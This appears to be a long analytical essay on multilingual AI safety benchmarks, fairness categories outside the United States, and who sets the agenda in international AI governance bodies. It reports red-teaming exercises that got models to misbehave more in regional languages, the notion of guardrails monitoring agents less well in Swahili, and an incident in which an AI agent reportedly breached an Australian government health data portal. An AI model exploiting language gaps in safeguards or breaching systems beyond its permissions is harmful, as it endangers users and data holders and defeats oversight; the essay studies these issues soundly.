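Adding languages to a benchmark doesn't necessarily add new questions. A good Hausa translation of an American question about pirated software wouldn't reveal that a model recommends a poisonous product sold in Kano. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test for South East Asia, criticises most multilingual benchmarks for relying on translated English prompts. Of the 37 benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, only two were pure translations, but only eight consisted entirely of native material. The other 27 were synthetic or mixed several sources.

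### How well safeguards work in other languages

Even leading models used to be much less safe in other languages than in English. In *All Languages Matter* (2023), ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of English prompts and 15.9% of prompts in other languages.

A smaller gap remains in some models. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the same 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. If the true English rate were also 9.3%, the chance of getting no unsafe answers in 75 attempts would be less than one in a thousand. However, another small model judged the answers, and it may have made more mistakes in Yoruba than in English. *UbuntuGuard* found that guardrail models from every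 family it tested scored highest in English.

The best evidence against a general safety gap between English and other languages comes from *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got a perfect safety score of 1.00, in English alone and across four languages including English. The other twelve models scored 0.03 lower on average across the four languages than in English alone, though three of them scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53, which implies a score of about 0.49 in the three languages other than English.

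These results suggest that developers can largely close the gap for widely used languages. They are less informative about Yoruba. Two perfect scores could also mean the test was too easy for the strongest models.

Many tests also check only whether a model refuses a harmful request. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that they miss models that go along with a user's dangerous assumption. These tests would probably miss the Hausa case too, because asking whether a product is safe is not a request that a model should refuse.

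### A joint test by government institutes

Governments have started to test models in languages other than English. In 2025 Singapore organised an exercise in which people in nine countries tried to make models misbehave in ten Asia-Pacific languages. They succeeded more often in the regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Asia, Europe, Australia, Canada and Kenya then published a larger joint test. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. On average, human reviewers considered 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English.

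English did worse than some languages on privacy, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The gap between English and the average of the other languages would be smaller. The institutes also reported only one run per language, on models that were already old by 2026.

The test needed the institutes' human reviewers because an AI judge disagreed with them on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, which is as large as the gap between languages that the test was trying to measure. The most common reason was that the judge accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. Yet 26 of the studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed used only automated scoring.

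Of the 699 original prompts, 651 came from Meta and the industry consortium MLCommons, and 48 came from a Japanese research institute, so Telugu reviewers had to assess answers about the parentage of someone in Yokohama. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts about malicious uses no longer made sense in that context.

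Kenya's team reviewed and analyzed the Kiswahili answers but didn't choose the models or define the measures. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls this "extractive collaboration". The label seems a little harsh, because the institutes discussed the categories of harm together, and the prompts and models are public, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test.

A Kenyan ministry might instead have asked which model to use in Kiswahili. The two models' results in that language differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of language. The published results don't show which model did better, so the ministry couldn't use them to pick one.

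### Fairness categories outside the United States

Researchers who measure fairness have to decide which groups to compare. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) argued that the usual groups, values and methods are Western. They based this on 36 interviews and a study of how Indian organisations use algorithms.

Later work supports their point about groups. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Unveiling the blindspots*, examined 36 datasets used in 142 fairness papers. Of the datasets from a single continent, 21 were from North America, five from Europe, two each from Asia and South America, and none from Africa. Simson and colleagues also compared eight legal texts from around the world. All eight prohibited discrimination based on religion or something close to it, but none of the datasets recorded religion.

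Seventeen of the 36 datasets included race, but papers used it in 167 of the 233 cases that Simson and colleagues could reconstruct. Researchers therefore focused on race even more than the available data required, partly because they kept reusing the same few datasets.

An invented Indian lender shows what this can hide. It uses a model to decide on 1,000 loan applications, and an auditor checks the results for demographic parity, a standard measure that compares approval rates between groups:

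$$\text{gap} = P(\text{approved} \mid \text{group A}) - P(\text{approved} \mid \text{group B})$$

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Women | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Hindus | 800 | 544 | 68% |
| Muslims | 200 | 56 | 28% |

The gap between men and women is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, so the model passes. The gap between Hindus and Muslims is 0.68 − 0.28 = 0.40, but the auditor can't see it if the data has no column for religion. The model can still discriminate without that column, because surnames and neighbourhoods can reveal much of the same information. The same could happen with caste.

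A fairness formula works as well in Lucknow as in Chicago, but the groups it compares need to change. An audit of a Kenyan lender that used American racial categories would put nearly every applicant in one group, so it would detect almost no bias even if the lender favoured one ethnic community. The change is smaller in Latin America, where the Colombian project SESGO kept gender and race but also needed to include social class and nationality.

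There can be good reasons not to collect such data. A list of borrowers by religion would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and European datasets rarely record race. Simson and colleagues accept that such reasons exist but doubt they explain the whole pattern.

Adding the right column might not be enough either. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adjusting models to local groups can be "window dressing" in India, where data is often unreliable and the people who build the systems are far removed from oppressed communities. In the lender's case, equal approval rates wouldn't help people who never apply because they have no bank account. Interviews can reveal problems that a count of datasets would miss, though these thirty-six can't establish how common those problems are.

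### Problems that may be the same everywhere

Researchers don't need local knowledge to study model theft or the loss of human control over AI. Thieves who copy a model's files can run them in any country, and an AI system that escaped human control in California could also cause harm in Nairobi. Researchers may do better work on these problems near the companies that have the largest models, so concentrating the research in a few places could help.

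Some technical evidence supports this view. Lemofouet and colleagues cite one study in which models' refusals depended on a similar internal pattern in different languages, and another in which safety training in a few well-chosen languages helped in many others. If these results hold up, someone who studies a model only in English may still make it safer for Hausa speakers. The 2019 survey of conference authors also found that researchers with Asian first degrees rated alignment at least as important as Americans did, so it isn't just a Californian concern.

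But solutions to a universal problem can work better in some places than in others. Lemofouet and colleagues note that researchers have hardly validated most of the promising methods in African languages. They also cite evidence that adapting a model to a new language can weaken its safeguards, even when the training data is harmless. A team in Lagos is more likely to run into this problem than one working only in English. A more speculative concern is that protection against loss of control could also depend on language, if the guardrail monitoring an AI agent worked less well in Swahili than the agent did.

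Specialisation is reasonable only if someone else covers the topics left out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), dropped the previous edition's coverage of bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. It was meant to complement other work, including a United Nations scientific panel. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that AI safety in India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, so he might define the field differently.

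### Telling distortion from specialisation

The most direct test of whether results transfer would be to take a safeguard developed in English and try it in 20 other languages, with native speakers writing the prompts and people judging the responses. If it worked equally well, the narrow geography would have done little harm to that research. On current evidence, the strongest models would probably pass in widely used languages, while small open models would probably fail in Swahili and Bengali.

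Another test is to compare research attention with the number of people exposed to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Lower use in those regions could justify somewhat less testing for now, but hardly a tendency to study Italian more often than Hindi, unless Italian speakers faced much greater risks.

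A conference could easily test whether reviewers prefer papers on some languages by asking them to rate abstracts that are identical except for the language studied. If the Swahili version got lower scores than the English one, at least part of the gap in research between languages would come from reviewers rather than researchers' own choices.

Researchers who move would provide evidence about the effect of location itself. Someone who worked on Kiswahili safety tests in Nairobi might switch to studying loss of control after moving to Berkeley. A database of papers could record the switch, but someone would have to ask her why she made it. If new arguments persuaded her that loss of control mattered more, her choice would be reasonable specialisation. If she still thought the Kiswahili work was more important but couldn't get it funded or published, that would be distortion.

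## Who sets the agenda in international reports, summits and institutes

By late 2026 international bodies were consulting experts on AI from dozens of countries, but a handful of countries still did most of the drafting and hosting. Lists of contributors often don't distinguish between these roles. People who are consulted, such as an expert in Nairobi reviewing a draft report on AI risks, can point out errors and gaps, but the drafters choose the topics, evidence and wording. Funders decide whether the work happens at all, and hosts choose the title, programme and guests.

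### The International AI Safety Report

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated experts to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The panel "provided technical feedback only", according to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The writers jointly had full discretion over the content, and Bengio, as chair, is ultimately responsible for it.

The table is an original count of the writers and senior advisers by the country of their employer. The senior advisers reviewed a later draft.

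| Employer's country | Writers | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 4 |
| Rest of Europe | 5 | 4 |
| Canada | 2 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 2 |
| Latin America | 0 | 2 |
| Africa and the rest of Asia | 0 | 0 |
| Independent or unclear | 3 | 2 |

American and British institutions employ two thirds of the writers. The American third is close to the country's share of NeurIPS authors, but Britain has only 4% of first authors there and China has about 37% of authors:

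$$R_{\text{UK}} = \frac{33}{4} \approx 8 \qquad R_{\text{China}} = \frac{3}{37} \approx 0.08$$

Reclassifying a few doubtful cases would not remove Britain's lead. However, one more Chinese writer would double China's ratio. NeurIPS is also an imperfect comparison, because many of the writers study policy.

The senior advisers are a little more varied. Two are at Tsinghua, one is in Brazil and one is in Chile. None works for an African institution. Jane Munga is a fellow in the Carnegie Endowment's Africa programme, according to Carnegie's notice of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the table counts her under the United States.

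Britain also does most of the administration. Nine of the secretariat's 14 staff are at the UK AI Security Institute and five are at Mila in Montreal. Mila's share of the staff is larger than it was for the first edition. The British state owns the copyright.

Outside reviewers came from a wider range of places. They included the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Equiano Institute and companies from Rwanda and Kenya. The 18 companies that reviewed a draft also included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer.

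Bengio writes that the decision to narrow the 2026 edition's scope followed "extensive consultation". A panel member could have argued for keeping the chapter on bias, but only the writers could restore it to the report.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain's guest list from 2023 still seems to affect whom the writers consult. Twenty-eight countries signed the declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park that November. The countries named as nominating the 2026 panel are the same ones without the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand. (The published list may be incomplete, so there could be an American nominee too.)

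As host, the British government made the most capable models the main subject of the Bletchley summit. The summit's declaration warned of misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks, but also mentioned fairness, privacy and human rights. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, where leaders put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety. Sixteen companies also promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

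France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit and made India co-chair. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. India then hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the series in a developing country. The Indian organisers chose seven themes, of which only one was safe and trusted AI, while others covered skills, economic development and access to computing power. In his foreword to Bengio's report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called fair access to computing power and data essential. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in 2027.

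The American government was also moving away from the Bletchley agenda, so the new hosts were only partly responsible for this change. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. The American and British governments then removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes during 2025. Severe risks still stayed on the programme, since the organisers planned to showcase Bengio's report in New Delhi.

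### Government institutes and meetings of scientists

The government institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its founders were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Members' influence can vary considerably, as Kenya's limited part in the joint language test showed.

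China was not a founder, and one practical difficulty is that several Chinese bodies split the work that a single institute does in Britain or the United States. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), the technology consultant Paul Triolo says he thinks these bodies are becoming credible partners for joint research on testing. But he found little public evidence that the most technically capable of them, Shanghai AI Laboratory, can demand access to other developers' models before release.

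Scientists can meet without settling which institute represents each country. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety met near Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in 2025. In Beijing they agreed on "red lines", things AI systems should not do, such as copying themselves without human approval. Chinese participants sign these statements as equals, which gives them more influence than a seat on an advisory panel would. However, the groups are small, the organisers choose the guests, and no signatory can commit a government.

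The Singapore Consensus brought in more people and more government institutes. Its organisers were less Anglo-American than the people who wrote Bengio's report, since Singapore hosted the meeting and a Tsinghua professor helped plan it. But the 2025 document started from the first edition of that report, so a change of host doesn't necessarily change the list of problems.

### The United Nations panel

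The UN has gone furthest in sharing the drafting among countries. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against (AP, 2026). An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, objected that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in a statement that the members came from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies.

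The members of the UN's scientific panel on AI represent 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The United States, China and Germany have two members each and every other country has one, so Saint Kitts and Nevis has as many as Japan, which the partial list in IISD's *UN Secretary General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) confirms. The United States and China each have 5% of the seats, a small fraction of their shares of NeurIPS authors.

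The nationalities of the members of the UN's AI panel don't show all their connections to American companies. Four members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to Tony Oweke in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). AP describes both American members as university professors, one of them retired, so all four company employees must represent other countries. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, alleges close ties between the panel and donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties wouldn't prove that the donors had influenced the panel's findings, but a count of members by country would miss them.

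Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that besides seats on the panel, they asked for governments to have a larger part in nominating experts and some role in guiding the panel. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting panel has a broad membership, and its members answer to no government.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a fuller one for 2027, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. A few days later, governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose organisers received more than 1,500 submissions. Graylin and colleagues report that most groups outside government ranked safety first, while governments prioritised capacity building, meaning the skills and institutions that countries need to use and regulate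 AI. If governments generally share that priority, the summits might have turned towards development under almost any host outside the main AI powers.

A later vote was much closer. On 25 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the EU had objected. Russia had proposed the draft, which supports the work of the panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The EU had welcomed the panel's appointment in February, so it probably objected more to something in the Russian text, or to Russia's sponsorship, than to the panel.

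### China's cooperation organisation

China set up and hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). No G7 or EU country signed, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*.

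WAICO was still taking shape in late 2026. It had 38 founding members by November, and China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to 曹 and 孙's report for China's state news agency, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). At the members' first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, says it took effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for Russia's decree approving it.

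So far China is offering mainly training and infrastructure. When WAICO began, Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with South East Asia and the African Union. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, describes two views of WAICO. In one, it is a rival to the UN that lets China set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology. In the other, it complements the UN, because its services closely match those of a fund that Guterres has proposed. Graylin thinks the first view is right about China's intentions and the second is right about the programme's content.

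He recommends that Western governments take part in WAICO's technical work or become observers rather than boycott it. That seems sensible for a ministry that wants to know which safety tests WAICO will adopt. But Western participation could lend authority to standards under which political censorship counts as safety.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, which 24 часа's *Радио Китай* describes from the Chinese side. Concordia AI says a new dialogue began in May 2026. In September, Trump and Xi agreed on regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

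The US and Chinese governments planned a round of talks for November, but no public account seems to confirm that it took place. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The leaders were due to meet again in December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

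In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo says that an incident channel would first require the US and Chinese governments to make their own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other. A likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Graylin suggests starting with shared definitions and reporting forms, and cites the 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet ships avoid dangerous encounters at sea.

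Observers also disagree about what the talks should cover. Graylin's contacts in China convinced him that proposals about loss of control would fail, and that cooperation against criminals or terrorists using AI was more likely to succeed. But Triolo, who attended the same Shanghai conference, saw growing Chinese interest in loss of control.

### Whether safety agendas are Anglo-American

Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, told the General Assembly in February that the bloc had consistently asked for "the fair inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance" (UN, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that an earlier UN advisory body had found that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. Samuel Segun and his co-authors extend the argument from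 which countries take part to which subjects are covered, with a much broader African safety agenda.

The list of the report writers' employers supports the complaint about who drafts it. It is harder to show that other drafters would have had different priorities. The UN panel offers a rough test, because its members come from many more countries. Its co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, summed up its preliminary findings by saying that progress isn't slowing, power is concentrating and "control is not guaranteed". The panel also reported that poor machine translation can affect medical diagnoses, and that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers.

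A broader membership therefore seems to have added subjects without displacing loss of control. This is good evidence that people outside California and London also worry about it. But Bengio is the panel's other co-chair, and a panel with a different chair might have given loss of control less space. The panel also reviews existing research, much of which comes from the same few countries.

### Whether broad participation weakens technical work

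Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to treat AI's risks with more urgency. But he was complaining about the broad agenda, and a meeting with many participants can still have a narrow one. Oweke comes closer to explaining how participation itself could do harm. He argues that too much government involvement can damage a scientific body's credibility and slow its work. For example, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel, and its assessments take six or seven years. The most capable AI models would be obsolete long before such a report appeared.

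Supporters of broad participation can point out that the UN's AI panel took less than five months from its appointment to its preliminary report. Oweke himself doesn't want governments shut out, because they may ignore findings that seem irrelevant to them. Some technical work also needs more countries to take part, since the institutes could not have checked answers in Telugu or Kiswahili without people who read those languages.

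A preliminary report produced quickly can skip some of the review that makes the climate assessments reliable. Ressa also said that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. This requirement protects the panel's reputation but could exclude an early warning that only a few specialists can assess. Bengio's smaller writing team has more freedom to discuss such a warning and explain how uncertain it is.

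### Whether the United States and China matter most

Kristy Loke, a research fellow at MATS who studies Chinese AI policy, argues that the United States and China face similar risks and, as the leading AI powers, have the most to lose from unsafe development. This is plausible given the UN panel's figures. The two countries together have 90% of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers, and their companies develop nearly all the leading general-purpose models. If both governments required the same test before release, it would cover nearly all of the most capable models.

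Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel at the Council on Foreign Relations that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the limit of what the relationship between the United States and China allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides wary of restraint. Events in November fit his view. The American government tightened its restrictions on advanced chips days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump told the leaders there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

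The results also affect other countries. Guterres said at WAICO's launch that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI for everyone. In a recent incident, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. Canberra would not have received a warning through a channel that connects only Washington and Beijing.
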